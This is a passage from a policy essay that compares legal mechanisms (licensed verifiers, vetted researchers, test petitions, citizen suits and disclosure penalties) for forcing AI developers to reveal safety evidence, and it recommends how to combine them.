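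In 2017 American prosecutors dropped a child-pornography case rather than reveal the code that the FBI had used to identify the defendant. An AI company might similarly accept defeat in one lawsuit to keep a document away from hundreds of other claimants. Judges would therefore need the power to impose daily fines on companies that withhold evidence, as well as to apply a presumption against them. They would still have to protect trade secrets.

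This option costs the public little because it works within cases that courts already hear. The main risk of abuse is that someone brings a speculative claim to see a competitor's records. Courts can reduce that risk by requiring a plausible claim before ordering disclosure and by limiting who sees the evidence. But the option would not help the academic or the Midas Project, because neither has a lawsuit.

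### Which options work together

The table compares the five options as their model laws or bills now stand.

| Option and model | Who may use it | What it opens | If the company refuses | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act, proposed) | Licensed bodies that developers hire | Records, staff and systems; the public sees redacted reports | Officials can seek up to $1 million a day | Verifiers may go easy on the companies that hire them |
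| Vetted researchers (Digital Services Act, Article 40) | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Non-public platform data, but not AI models as such | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | Delay, staff costs and leaks |
| Petitions for tests (Toxic Substances Control Act) | Anyone, but a federal lawsuit requires standing | A compulsory test, if the agency or a court agrees | The agency can penalise a company that defies a test order | Long lawsuits and tactical petitions |
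| Citizen suits (Clean Air Act) | Anyone with standing, after 60 days' notice | Usually no new records beyond discovery | A court can order compliance and impose penalties | Lawsuits brought for the fees |
| Penalty for refusing disclosure (EU product liability rules) | Injured people with a plausible claim | Relevant evidence the company holds | The court presumes a defect | The company may prefer to lose |

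The best pair of reforms would be petitions and licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. Congress could let anyone petition for one and require the department to decide within 90 days and publish its reasons, subject to court review. Petitioners should also be able to challenge a test much narrower than the one they requested, to avoid a repeat of the PFAS case.

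The Midas Project could then ask for an assessment of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A verifier that already had access to OpenAI's systems would do the assessment, and the group would get an answer without handling any secrets. This would add much less risk of leaks than giving the group access, and the department could still reject poorly supported requests. Petitioners would need some initial evidence, so Congress should also narrow the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

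Vetted researchers would complement the verifiers, because they could choose their own questions and would have to publish their results. They would work best alongside a safe harbour for people who test public models. A researcher could find a problem in a public model, then apply for deeper access to study it.

Private lawsuits should cover duties whose breach anyone can check, such as the duty to publish a framework, include the promised risk ratings or answer a petition on time. A developer given 60 days' notice could fix the omission and avoid the case. Sending any penalty to the Treasury would remove much of the incentive that worries Goldberg and Hansen. Whether a model is safe enough is better left to the verifiers and the department.

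A penalty for refusing disclosure would help the bereaved family most, and the verifiers would make it more useful. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep unredacted assessments for at least five years, and its exemption from public-records requests would not stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. But those assessments would cover only catastrophic risks. Unless Congress widened them to include self-harm, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the family might win an order for records and find that nobody had tested for self-harm risks.
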